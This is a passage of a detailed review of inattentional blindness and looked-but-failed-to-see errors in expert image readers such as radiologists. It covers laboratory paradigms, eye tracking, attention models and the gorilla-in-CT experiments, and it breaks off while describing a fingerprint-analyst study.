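# Inattentional blindness and looked-but-failed-to-see errors in expert image readers

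## What inattentional blindness is and how images are read

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while attention is on another task. Psychologists know it mainly from the laboratory, but it may also explain some misses in medicine. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in whom a 15 cm fragment of an epidural catheter, a thin tube that delivers drugs near the spinal cord, remained for 12 years. Doctors had several chances to spot it on X-rays and on computed tomography (CT) scans, which use X-rays to build cross-sectional images of the body.

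The case alone does not show why they missed the fragment. Perhaps nobody looked at it, or perhaps somebody looked straight at it and took it for something harmless. A looked-but-failed-to-see error is any failure to report a clearly visible item in front of the eyes, whatever the cause and whether or not the person expected the item. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) applies the term to typos that a proofreader misses and to simple search experiments, in which people looking for a letter T among Ls typically miss it on 5 to 10% of the trials that contain one. Inattentional blindness is a looked-but-failed-to-see error in which the item was unexpected and the person's attention was elsewhere.

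The term "looked but failed to see" comes from road-accident research. Drivers interviewed after a collision often say they looked towards the motorcyclist or pedestrian but did not see them. Brown (2002) reports in *A review of the 'looked but failed to see' accident causation factor* that most such accidents happen in daylight and involve a failure to give way or to avoid an object in the road. Brown also called for research into how often drivers at fault use the phrase as an excuse and how often police officers record it by default. Expectation seems to matter. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Motorcycles Are Missed Because Drivers Aren't Looking for Them*, 65% of participants missed a motorcycle, while 31% missed a taxi in the same position. Investigators of real crashes seldom have a record of the driver's gaze. *Change blindness in simulated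 driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* points out that without one, they cannot establish that the driver looked at all.

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, face a similar problem. They call an abnormality retrospectively visible if the first reader missed it but it is plain once someone points it out. Wolfe and colleagues note that such findings regularly lead to malpractice suits. Saying that the reader "failed to see" the abnormality is still ambiguous. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish failures of perception from later failures, such as seeing an object but forgetting it or lacking the confidence to mention it.

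### Two laboratory tasks

The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock coined the term inattentional blindness. In their task, a cross appears on a screen for much less than a second, and the participant judges which of its two arms is longer. After two or three trials, another object appears with the cross in the critical trial. The experimenter then asks whether the participant saw anything besides the cross. In the version of the protocol published by JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods, the experimenter also asks anyone who answers yes to describe the object and say where it was.

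Two control trials follow. In the first, the participant still judges the cross but now has reason to think something else might appear. In the second, the participant ignores the cross and looks for the extra object. Mack and Rock measured inattentional blindness as the share of people who noticed the object on this last trial minus the share who noticed it on the critical trial. The subtraction excludes people who could not have seen the object under any conditions.

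Between 25 and 75% of participants miss the object, depending mostly on where the cross is. Simons and Chabris (1999) explain in *Gorillas in our midst* that about 25% miss it when the cross is at the centre of gaze and the object is slightly to one side. About 75% miss it when the cross is off to the side and the object is exactly where their eyes are pointing. The second arrangement is more instructive for image reading because it separates where people look from where they attend, and it shows that looking directly at an object does little to ensure they notice it. Meaning can still draw attention, since people usually notice their own name in this task but tend to miss it if one letter is different.

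Looking at an image flashed for a fifth of a second is very different from a radiologist's daily work. The other main laboratory task lasts longer. In the 1970s Ulric Neisser and his colleagues showed people films of ball games in which a woman with an open umbrella walked among the players, and in one version only six of 28 viewers reported her. Neisser had superimposed separate films, which made everyone look ghostly, so sceptics could attribute the misses to the odd picture. To test this, Simons and Chabris filmed two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs for 75 seconds. About 45 seconds in, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for five seconds. Half of the viewers saw superimposed films and half saw ordinary footage. Each viewer counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of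 its bounce passes and aerial passes.

Afterwards the experimenters asked each viewer up to four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Simons and Chabris excluded people who had heard of such experiments or had lost count, which left 192 viewers, 12 in each of 16 conditions. Of these, 46% missed the unexpected event. Viewers missed the gorilla more often than the umbrella woman, with 56% failing to see it. The ghostly look of the superimposed films explained only part of the effect, since 58% missed the event in those films and 33% missed it in the ordinary ones. In the best-known version, the gorilla stops, faces the camera and thumps its chest, and half of a separate group of 12 viewers missed it.

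Two further results are relevant to expert readers. The harder count lowered the noticing rate from 64% to 45%. The black gorilla was noticed by 58% of those who followed the black team, compared with 27% of those who followed the white team. A person's attentional set, the features and categories that the task has prepared them to notice, can therefore make them more or less likely to notice an object that nobody mentioned.

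### What a strict test requires

People miss things in many experiments. Hults and colleagues count these misses as inattentional blindness only if the study meets three conditions.

The object must be entirely unexpected, because a participant who suspects that something odd may appear will reserve some attention for it. The main task must not require detecting the object. If an experimenter asks a radiologist to look for a fracture and report anything else abnormal, every abnormality is part of the task, and missing one is simply a failure at the task. The experimenter must also measure noticing directly, by asking participants whether they saw the object or by recording an action that clearly shows they did. Evidence that their eyes rested on the object is not enough, because people can look right at something and not report it. Many of the medical studies that Hults and colleagues reviewed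 fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

The first condition limits each person to one critical trial. Once someone has noticed the gorilla, or has merely heard the question about it, they will be on the lookout for gorillas, so later trials no longer test inattentional blindness. One yes or no per person is very little data by the standards of perception research, where a participant may complete hundreds of trials. If half of all radiologists would miss a given object, a study of 24 of them could easily find a miss rate anywhere from 30 to 70%. The design also cannot measure how prone any one reader is to such misses.

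Planting two unexpected objects in the same image does not avoid this problem. A participant who spots one may start searching for more, which inflates the noticing rate for the other. Two objects also give each participant two chances to notice something. If each object alone has a 50% chance of being noticed, and the chances are independent, three-quarters of participants will notice at least one. Hults and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report, at a minimum, how many people noticed the first object that they detected.

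### Other reasons for missing what is there

Several other kinds of miss can look much like inattentional blindness to an observer. The closest is a failure of divided attention, in which the reader knows that an item may be present and has some attention to spare for it, but not enough. If a radiologist searching a chest scan for lung cancer overlooks a visible pneumonia, the miss is probably of this kind, because every radiologist knows that pneumonia may turn up. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it may matter to a hospital trying to prevent such errors. Scores on tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide or direct their attention, yet a meta-analysis of 38 articles, which Hults and colleagues summarise, found little sign that such scores predict who notices an unexpected object. A hospital might therefore hope to reduce divided-attention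 errors through selection or training, but it might do better to address inattentional blindness by adding a second reviewer with a different task.

In satisfaction of search, a reader finds one abnormality and then misses another. For example, a radiologist who finds one lesion on a radiograph may stop looking and never report a second. Both lesions may be of the kind the radiologist was looking for, so the second need not be unexpected.

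The prevalence effect is the rise in missed targets as targets become rarer. A reader looking for the right abnormality on CT scans may still miss it more often if very few of them contain it. Wolfe and colleagues attribute this mostly to a change in the reader's threshold: the reader can pick out the abnormality as well as before, but needs more evidence before reporting it and gives up sooner on a scan that seems empty.

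Plain misjudgement differs from all of these because the reader notices the object. Chong and Lee (2026), in *Retained Guidewire Following Bedside Femoral Venous Catheterization*, describe a 62-year-old man who had a guidewire, the thin wire over which doctors thread a catheter, left in a vein. Radiographs taken within hours of each other showed the wire moving from the large vein of the abdomen up to the neck. The clinicians saw it but at first mistook it for an imaging artefact. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* also classifies under-detection separately from errors in which the reader detects a finding but misinterprets it.

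These causes can also combine. A reader may miss an abnormality because it is rare, unrelated to the reason for the scan, and on an image that already contains an obvious lesion. The written report will be the same whichever cause was responsible.

### How a radiologist reads a chest CT

A chest X-ray is a single flat picture. A chest CT is a stack of hundreds of thin cross-sections, or slices, which the radiologist scrolls through one at a time. The eyes move across the current slice while the hand controls depth. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) explain why readers often scroll back and forth through the same few slices. A lung nodule, a small roundish spot that may be an early cancer, appears and disappears within a short part of the stack, whereas a blood vessel, which can look just like a nodule on any one slice, continues through many.

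Radiologists search a stack of image slices in different ways. In one experiment, 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules. Some were "drillers", who keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through its depth. Others were "scanners", who move slowly in depth and look widely across each slice. Wu and Wolfe see too little evidence to recommend either method, and readers of three-dimensional breast images seem to use both at once. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* (Ba, Shams and colleagues, 2020) examined how the number of passes through the stack relates to performance.

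Readers do not inspect every part of an image, and radiologists tend to look at less of it as they gain experience, having learnt where abnormalities do and do not occur. Wu and Wolfe cite an estimate that radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, but that this portion contained 75% of the nodules. Searching this way is usually efficient, but it makes readers more likely to miss an abnormality in an unlikely place.

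A scan usually comes with a clinical question, such as whether the patient has lung nodules, and that question shapes the radiologist's search. But the radiologist is also responsible for incidental findings, which are medically relevant abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a breast mass at the edge of a lung CT. Strict tests of inattentional blindness are therefore hard to carry out with real disease, because radiologists always have some reason to expect abnormalities they weren't asked about. A gorilla pasted into a lung CT avoids this problem, but it does not resemble anything a radiologist will need to report.

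### What an eye tracker records

Asking readers where they looked is of little use. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe report, people viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for about 12 eye movements, and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. The participants were not radiologists reading scans, but Wu and Wolfe suspect that radiologists have equally poor memories of what they examined.

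An eye tracker estimates many times a second where on the screen a reader is looking. Software then sorts these samples into fixations, which are pauses of about a quarter of a second with the centre of vision on one spot, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical set-up. Three radiologists sat about 60 cm from a monitor and read 180 chest X-rays while a tracker took 60 samples a second, or roughly 15 per fixation. Before each session, every reader looked at 16 known points to calibrate the tracker.

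Researchers use this record to calculate dwell time, the total time the gaze rests on a given region, and the time before the gaze first reaches it. When Matsumoto and colleagues showed the X-rays without any computer markings, each radiologist's median time to reach the nodule or mass was between one and three seconds, and their median dwell time on it was between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds. For a CT stack, researchers must also match the gaze to the slice on screen at that moment, and can then estimate the volume of the scan that the reader searched.

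These figures depend on what counts as looking. Matsumoto and colleagues drew a box around each lesion and added a margin of 1.1 degrees of visual angle, about 12 mm on their screen. The functional visual field, the area around the point of fixation within which a reader can recognise a target, may be larger. One study of faint lung nodules put its effective radius at 3.5 degrees, which gives a circle with about ten times the area of one with a radius of 1.1 degrees. Another study showed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds and found that detection fell by half when the nodule lay 5 degrees from the point of fixation. An estimate of the percentage of a lung that a reader "covered" is therefore only as reliable as the radius used to calculate it, although comparisons between two conditions with the same radius are safer.

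Eye trackers also lose data. In the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, one of the three radiologists had usable recordings for only 74 of 96 images in one session, because the device captured half or less of the gaze samples on the others. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, radiologists wore tracking glasses accurate to about half a degree, and the researchers lost data from one of their 19 readers because of poor calibration.

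Even a perfect eye-tracking recording shows only where the eyes were pointing. Researchers use these recordings to sort misses into search errors, where the gaze never reached the target, recognition errors, where it rested there briefly, and decision errors, where it lingered. Search errors can be observed almost directly, although the result depends on the radius assumed around the point of gaze. For the other two, researchers must infer what the reader made of the target from how long they looked at it, and a reader may look at a spot for a full second while thinking about the vessel beside it.

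## Theory: how a visible object under the gaze can be missed

Wolfe and colleagues describe the few steps needed to get from looking at an object to reporting it, and argue that the same steps can explain why people miss typos, cyclists and tumours. They call these misses "normal blindness" because they think a normally working visual system produces them. Their model, a framework for explaining errors, combines several older ideas about attention and decision-making. They did not fit the whole model to data.

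### What a person can take in during one fixation

Wolfe and colleagues use the search for a T among Ls to show that people cannot process everything inside the functional visual field in one fixation. About 17 letters lie close enough to the point of fixation for a person to identify them without moving their eyes. A fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds, and a plausible processing rate for this task is 20 letters per second, which researchers estimate from how much longer people take to respond when the display contains more letters. At that rate, a person can identify only four or five letters per fixation. At 40 to 50 letters per second, about the highest rate that anyone proposes, they could identify 8 to 12.

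Even if people identify 12 letters, five others within range go unidentified. The argument holds whether people examine letters one after another or several at a time, because it depends only on how many they get through per second. It is also another reason to be cautious about how much of a lung a radiologist "covered". If lung tissue is like a display of letters, the radiologist may have identified less than a third of what lay within the assumed radius.

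People make about four fixations per second, so an object often gets more than one chance to be selected. Suppose, for illustration, that the T stays in range for n fixations, that 17 letters are always in range, and that the person selects letters at random, starting afresh at each fixation. If they identify five letters per fixation, the probability that they never select the T is (12/17)^n. If they identify 12, it is (5/17)^n.

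| Fixations with the T in range | T never selected, at 5 letters per fixation | T never selected, at 12 letters per fixation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 25% | under 1% |
| 9 | 4% | close to 0% |

Nine fixations take about two seconds. The assumption of random selection matters a great deal, because a person who never checked the same letter twice would get through all 17 in four fixations, even at the slower rate. Some randomness is realistic for plain displays of letters. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe found in *Errors in visual search* that misses of a clearly visible T were almost entirely random. But radiologists do not select parts of a scan at random, and their expertise can make the odds of finding a target much better or much worse.

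### Thresholds and timers

After selecting an object, a person still has to identify it. In the model, evidence builds up separately for each possible identity, and the person identifies the object when the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. Someone looking at a photograph of bread rolls quickly gathers evidence for bread rolls, a little for rocks and almost none for a rabbit. Some identifications take longer because they need more evidence or because the evidence builds up more slowly. Seeing that something is a car takes less time than deciding that it is a luxury item.

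To show how this affects a search, Wolfe and colleagues imagine someone looking for white 3s and for letters from the second half of the alphabet, scattered over a mammogram. Evidence for a white 3 reaches its threshold quickly, evidence for a letter from the second half of the alphabet takes longer, and evidence for an unspecified but interesting object takes longest.

People can only work on a few objects at once, so they need a way to give up on unpromising ones. They can reject an object after identifying it as something irrelevant, such as the letter A. For cases where no tally reaches its threshold in a reasonable time, Wolfe and colleagues borrow an item timer from a model by Hawkins and Heathcote. When the time runs out, the person drops the object unidentified and selects another.

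People can miss something they looked at and attended to if the item timer runs out before they identify it. If the threshold is a and evidence grows at an average rate v, identification takes about a/v. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is 100 milliseconds for a white 3 and 200 for a late letter, and that the timer runs for 150. The person will usually identify the 3 and usually miss the letter. Because the evidence is noisy, they may identify the same letter on another occasion.

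A second timer ends the whole search. In the model, the prevalence effect arises because, when a target is rare, its tally starts further from its threshold and this timer runs out sooner.

It is not obvious how people know when to stop searching for something they haven't found. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* discusses the search for an orange target among red and green objects. The target stands out, so people find it equally fast however many other objects there are. They are also quick to report that there is no orange target, although nothing stands out in that case. They seem to rely on the thought "I would have found it". A radiologist who believes that any large mass would have caught their eye by now has a similar reason to move on to the next scan, but could miss one if that belief is wrong.

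### Why people think they have seen everything

People can identify only four or five letters in a fixation, but they don't experience the space around those letters as blank. Wolfe and colleagues explain this with non-selective processing, which gives people a rough statistical summary of the whole scene. People may be able to recognise the kind of scene from this summary, but they cannot tell from it whether a breast nodule is present or where it is. They experience their best guess about what is there, and after a quarter of a second they are likely to be convinced that they saw and understood whatever was in front of them.

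Because likely explanations are preferred, unlikely ones also require more evidence. This is usually helpful because it prevents errors such as mistaking a letter A for the Matterhorn based on their similar shape. But the item timer may run out before a radiologist has enough evidence to recognise something rare.

If this is right, a radiologist can sincerely report checking a region without having identified most of what was in it. Wolfe and colleagues point to patients with large blind areas in their vision, who may insist they see no gaps.

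### Attentional set and misguidance

People usually search efficiently because they know something about what they are looking for. Someone searching for a red T among red and black letters will hardly attend to the black ones. Wolfe and colleagues call this "guidance", and call it "misguidance" when it steers a person away from something important.

Their main example is a study in which most radiologists missed a gorilla that researchers had pasted into a lung CT. The radiologists were looking for small, white, round nodules, while the gorilla was large, black and irregular. A radiologist looking next to it might have had four or five plausible nodules within range, enough to take up the whole fixation. Those who did select the gorilla would have needed a lot of evidence to identify something so unlikely in a lung.

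Guidance could greatly change the figures for random selection. If a person randomly selects five of 17 objects per fixation, each object has a 29% chance of being selected, and the person would fail to select a given object in any of nine fixations about 4% of the time. If guidance cut that object's chance to 3% per fixation (again an invented number), the failure rate would rise to about 76%.

The laboratory evidence for attentional set is stronger than this one example. Simons and Chabris had already found that viewers who followed the team in black noticed the black gorilla more often, but a gorilla differs from basketball players in many ways besides colour. *How not to be Seen* (Most, Simons and colleagues, 2001) studied the effect with simpler moving displays, in which an unexpected object appeared while people attended to some items and ignored others. People were more likely to notice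 the object the more it resembled the attended items and the more it differed from the ignored ones.

Attentional sets can also involve meaning. Most (2013), in *Setting sights higher*, showed that preparing to notice a semantic category changes which unexpected objects people notice. Radiologists may therefore be prepared for "things that could be a nodule" as well as for small white spots. Horstmann and Ansorge (2016), in *Surprise capture and inattentional blindness*, propose that noticing a new object depends on how similar it is to the target, how much it stands out, and also whether it fits what the person expects.

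If misguidance explains these misses, radiologists looking for nodules should notice a white gorilla more often than a black one, and a small gorilla more often than a large one. The size prediction is more surprising, because large objects are normally easier to see. It cannot hold once the gorilla is too small to recognise.

Lungs look dark on CT, so a white gorilla would stand out more than a dark one whatever the radiologist was looking for. Researchers could control for this by asking other radiologists to search the same images for something large and dark. If the white gorilla's advantage came from attentional set, it should shrink or reverse for this group. Researchers would also have to ask what each radiologist saw, because someone might mark a small white gorilla as a nodule.

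### Specific targets and broad categories

Radiologists are supposed to look for incidental findings, unlike the gorillas used in inattentional blindness experiments. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, developed a task called mixed hybrid search to study how such findings are missed, using ordinary volunteers. Participants memorise three specific targets, such as a photograph of a particular shoe, and three categories, such as animals, fruit or furniture. They then search arrays of photographs and report whether any target is present. The specific targets stand in for the suspected diagnosis, and the categories stand in for incidental findings.

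In the first experiment, 12 participants missed 9% of the specific targets and 27% of the categorical ones. The difference depended strongly on how common each type was. When only a fifth of the targets were categorical, another group missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific targets. When the two types were equally common, the miss rates were 23% for categorical targets and 9% for specific ones. When four-fifths of the targets were categorical, the rates were 14% and 17%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

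The item timer could explain why adding specific targets to a search makes people miss more of the categorical ones. People take longer to decide that an object is a piece of fruit than to recognise one particular drink. If most targets are quick to identify, people learn to move on quickly and drop the slower ones before identifying them.

Satisfaction of search does not explain the result. In a third experiment, some displays contained one target of each type, and participants found both in about 61% of them, as expected from the separate detection rates if finding one target has no effect on finding the other.

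Forgetting the targets is also a poor explanation for these misses. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, cut the target list to one specific target and one category, and people still missed 26% of the categorical targets. On some trials, a red box marked one object and participants only had to say whether it was a target. They were right about 98% of the marked categorical targets, so they knew the categories. These trials also reminded participants of the targets, but did not reduce misses in the search itself.

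But none of this shows that people selected the objects they missed. Wolfe and colleagues see no reason to think that people selected categorical targets less often than specific ones, since random selection would not favour either type. Selection may not be random, though, because people know much more about which colour and shape to look for when they have seen a photograph of a particular red shoe than when the target is "furniture". Nartker and colleagues think it more likely that people looked at the categorical targets without working out what they were, but they allow that people may never have looked. Eye tracking could help to distinguish between these explanations.

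"Anything else abnormal" is an even broader category than furniture. It has no typical colour or shape to guide selection, and it covers many conditions, most of them rare. Radiologists also have to look for it alongside a more specific target that may be much quicker to recognise. According to every part of the model, it should therefore be the hardest kind of target to find. The 26% miss rate with a single category suggests that applying the instruction to each object in the time available is harder than remembering it.

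The comparison with radiology is limited because the participants had no medical training and a photograph of a chair is far less ambiguous than a faint shadow on a scan. Wu and Wolfe also point out that radiologists train to detect incidental findings and may have specific search strategies for them. A radiologist who always checks the ribs and then the edges of the breast tissue replaces part of the general search for "anything else abnormal" with narrower searches.

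### When an expected target suddenly becomes easy to see

Wrong expectations can also make people miss the thing they are looking for. Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness for a salient target in visual search*, asked people to find a closed ring among rings with a gap. For 32 trials the gaps were tiny, which made the closed ring hard to tell apart from the rest. On the 33rd trial, without warning, the gaps were much larger, so the same target should have been easy to find.

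In the first experiment, 54 people searched with no time limit. On the surprise trial, each additional ring in the display added 147 milliseconds to their search time, compared with 66 milliseconds on later easy trials.

In the second experiment of *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025), 25 participants saw brief displays and said whether the target was present. They missed 37% of targets in the hard trials. On the first easy trial, nine of them (36%) missed the target. The miss rate fell to 5% on later easy trials, so the displays were long enough for people to see it. With only 25 participants, the true rate on the first easy trial could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 55%, but even 20% is well above 5%.

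Ernst and colleagues describe this as a form of inattentional blindness. By the usual definition, it is a different kind of looked-but-failed-to-see error, because the participants expected the target and were searching for it, although they did not expect it to be easy to see.

On their poster, Ernst and colleagues suggest that people narrow their attention during the hard trials and keep it narrow when the easy display appears. On the surprise trial, most people fixated at least one ring right next to the target. If this explanation is correct, the 2022 model needs a functional visual field that changes with expectation as well as with the size of the target and the clutter around it. The example with 17 letters would then apply only to someone prepared to use that whole area.

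Other experiments give this explanation some support. In *Expectation-driven gain modulation of preparatory spatial attention*, a cue pointed to the target's location 75% of the time. The cue had a larger effect when participants expected crowded displays, as it should if they were focusing more narrowly on the cued location. But *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events* suggests a rival explanation. It found that surprise itself made people worse at detecting things, even when they did not have to shift their attention to another place. Perhaps the participants who missed the ring did so because the new display surprised them. Reversing the order, so that the surprising change does not call for a wider focus, could test this. The effect should persist if surprise caused it, but not if narrow attention did.

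Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may also be limited to searches with little guidance. In *Effort expectation and strategic cue use in visual search*, people who knew the target's colour in advance responded faster when a target was unexpectedly easy. A radiologist looking for white nodules has some such guidance, so it would be premature to conclude that a morning of subtle nodules makes radiologists miss an obvious one.

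### What would count against a single account

The model is hard to refute because it is flexible. A person may miss an object because they never selected it, because its threshold was too high, or because one of the timers ran out. If researchers choose among these explanations only after the fact, they can explain almost any miss. To test the model, they need to measure or change one part at a time.

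If the item timer causes people to miss categorical targets, paying them to spend longer on each object should reduce those misses. The explanation would be in doubt if people slowed down but missed just as many targets, or if eye tracking showed that they had rarely looked at the targets they missed.

Evidence about viewing time is difficult to explain by random selection. Suppose half of viewers miss an unexpected object in five seconds because they happen not to select it. If they keep selecting at random, only a quarter should miss it after ten seconds and an eighth after 15. In *Now or never*, Wood and Simons (2019) report three experiments, with about 1,500 people in total, in which doubling or even tripling the viewing time barely changed how many noticed the object. Those who noticed it did so soon after it appeared. Attentional set might explain this, if some people's set excludes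 the object for as long as it is there. In that case, the limit of four or five items per fixation would explain little about these misses. CT may be different, because an object reappears each time the radiologist scrolls back through the scan.

Some misses may happen after a person has seen the object. In their 2023 reply to the model, Nartker and colleagues discuss a driving-simulator study in which people sometimes failed to report a motorcycle they had looked at directly. The more head movements they made between looking at it and reporting, the more likely they were to leave it out, which suggests that they saw it and then forgot. The model has no step for forgetting, and Wolfe and colleagues list the role of memory as an open question. People may also not report an object because they are unsure they saw it, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* suggests that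 they underreport what they perceive. A high threshold could represent that caution, but the model would then need to distinguish the evidence required to see something from the evidence required to report it.

Differences between people could provide another test. If the same limits cause all these errors, people prone to one kind should be at least somewhat prone to the others. Hults and colleagues report a weak link between attention scores and noticing. This is only slight evidence against a single account, because each person had only one critical trial. Mixed hybrid search gives hundreds of trials per person, so researchers could use it to identify the people who miss the most categorical targets, then test whether a large group of them is also more likely to miss a gorilla.

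## Experiments that plant an absurd object in the image

Before researchers put gorillas into medical images, the radiologist E. James Potchen asked 100 other radiologists to look at 60 chest X-rays and say whether each one was normal. One X-ray had no left collarbone, and about 60% of the radiologists failed to mention this. When they heard that the X-rays came from annual check-ups, 58% still missed it.

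A collarbone is far larger than most abnormalities radiologists look for, but this was not a strict test of inattentional blindness, because a missing bone is an abnormality and noticing it was part of the task. The radiologists also had to remember that the bone should be there, since its absence left nothing to see. Chance may explain some of the misses, because the radiologists disagreed with one another about 20% of the time and with their own earlier readings 5 to 10% of the time.

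A National Geographic article about the first gorilla study mentions chest X-rays with a large anomaly as an early sign that trained image readers might be vulnerable to inattentional blindness. "We just wondered, how far could we push this?" said Trafton Drew, who led the study.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CTs for lung nodules and mark any they found. Each scan contained about ten nodules. The radiologists had around three minutes per scan and could scroll freely while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

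The fifth scan also contained a picture of a gorilla measuring 29 by 50 mm, about 48 times the size of an average nodule. It faded in and out over five of the scan's 239 slices, so it did not appear suddenly as the radiologists scrolled. Afterwards the experimenters asked each radiologist three increasingly specific questions about the last scan, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla. Hults and colleagues note that the paper does not specify exactly which answers counted as noticing.

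Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed the gorilla. With so few participants, the true rate among similar radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 95%, which is a clear majority even at the low end.

According to the eye tracker, 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it, for an average of 547 milliseconds. That is about two fixations, similar to the time that radiologists in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues typically spent on real nodules and masses in chest X-rays. These 12 misses are clear looked-but-failed-to-see errors. The other eight never looked directly at the gorilla, which may be why they missed it, though it may still have been inside their functional visual field.

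The gorilla was close to a lung nodule, so some of the 12 may have been examining the nodule, and 547 milliseconds may overstate how long they looked at the gorilla. Their failure to notice the gorilla would still be inattentional blindness, since attention to nodules is supposed to make people miss it.

The gorilla's faintness probably explains only some of the misses. Drew and colleagues tested how visible it was by asking observers to judge whether it was present, and the observers were right 88% of the time. If half of the trials contained a gorilla and observers guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew the answer about 76% of the time and guessed correctly on half of the rest. If radiologists had the same 24% chance of being unable to see the gorilla, about six of the 24 would have missed it for that reason. This is a rough estimate, but it is well short of the 20 who missed it.

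Satisfaction of search is another possible explanation, because the radiologists had usually found some nodules before they reached the gorilla. But their task was to mark every nodule, so finding one gave them no reason to stop. If earlier finds made them less careful, those who had marked the most nodules should have been the most likely to miss the gorilla. Only four radiologists noticed the gorilla, too few for this comparison to settle much.

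Drew and colleagues also gave the task to 25 people with no medical training. They were much worse at finding nodules, and none of them noticed the gorilla.

### Gorillas in other medical images

Sannes, Chaibi and McCarthy (2018), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, tried the same idea with chiropractic students, who learn to read X-rays as part of their course. They projected 20 X-rays of the pelvis onto a screen for 30 seconds each, and 51 students wrote down everything they found. Three of the X-rays contained a gorilla, at 50, 75 and 100% density. The denser gorillas were easier to see.

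Nearly everyone missed the faintest gorilla, which two of the 25 second-year students and three of the 26 fourth-years noticed. Each of the other two gorillas was noticed by one second-year (4%) and nine fourth-years (35%). This looks like a large benefit from two more years of training.

However, eight of the students said they had heard of the original gorilla study, six of them fourth-years. Sannes and colleagues repeated the analysis without these eight. The figures for the 75% gorilla fell to one of 23 second-years (4%) and four of 20 fourth-years (20%), and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

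Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that five of those eight students noticed the 75% gorilla, compared with five of the other 43. Sannes and colleagues report no significant correlation with knowledge of the earlier study, but they compared how many students in each year had heard of it, not how many of those students noticed the gorilla.

Students who knew about the study may have been looking for a gorilla. Seeing the gorilla may also have made students more likely to claim to know the study, since the last item on the questionnaire named *The invisible gorilla strikes again*. Either way, the fourth-years' better performance is weak evidence that training helps.

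Another problem with the design is that each student had three chances to notice a gorilla, and only the first tests inattentional blindness. Sannes and colleagues did not report the results for the first gorilla each student was shown.

A much larger study, *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (De Cassai, Negro and colleagues, 2021), recruited 699 anaesthetists from 17 countries through Facebook groups. The doctors planned the anaesthetic for five imaginary patients having minor operations. For each patient, they saw a medical history, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing and blood results. The fifth patient's X-ray had a gorilla's face inside the shadow of the heart.

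Only 34 doctors (4.9%) noticed the gorilla. De Cassai and colleagues had made it gradually less transparent until all 20 trainee doctors in a test group reported it. Another 20 trainees could see it on phone screens. So the gorilla was visible to people paying attention to the X-ray.

But the doctors in the survey may not have been looking carefully. All five patients had the same normal chest X-ray, apart from the gorilla, and anyone who realised this had little reason to study it a fifth time. The survey did not record where the doctors looked or for how long, so many may have barely glanced at it. If so, their misses reflect how people fill in an online survey more than what they can overlook while looking straight at it.

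De Cassai and colleagues also used a demanding measure of noticing. They asked "Any comment on Patient 5?", without asking directly about a gorilla, and counted anyone who mentioned an animal or called the heart's shadow abnormal. Some doctors may have seen the face but not mentioned it because they took it for a prank or a survey mistake, or felt too unsure. The 4.9% is therefore a minimum, and it is not directly comparable with the 17% of radiologists who noticed the gorilla in the lung scan.

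### Does expertise protect against inattentional blindness?

Drew and colleagues found that radiologists were more likely than untrained people to notice the gorilla (p = .0497). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups do not really differ. This one is just below .05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

The counts give almost the same figure. Four of the 49 people noticed the gorilla. If training made no difference, the chance that all four would be radiologists is

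(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ .050.

To four decimal places it is .0502, which is just on the other side of the threshold. If one of those four radiologists had missed the gorilla, the figure would be

(24 × 23 × 22) / (49 × 48 × 47) ≈ .110.

The evidence that radiologists did better therefore depends on one person. Also, the untrained group's true noticing rate could be as high as 14%, close to the radiologists' 17%.

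Expertise might help people notice unexpected objects, because practice makes a task easier and may free some attention for other things. People notice fewer unexpected objects when their main task is harder, as Simons and Chabris found when they had viewers keep two counts of the passes. In 2006 Daniel Memmert showed their film to 24 basketball players with around 12 years of experience and to 24 students. Fifteen of the players noticed the gorilla, but only eight of the students did. Perhaps the players found it easier to follow the ball.

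However, experts also learn which features matter for their task and which they can ignore. They may therefore be more likely than novices to miss an unexpected object that looks like something they have learnt to ignore.

An experiment with fingerprint analysts compared these two possibilities. Forty professional analysts from Australia and 40 novices, most of them students, decided whether each of six pairs of fingerprints matched. One print in the last pair contained a gorilla. The participants had no time limit and described their thoughts aloud as they worked.

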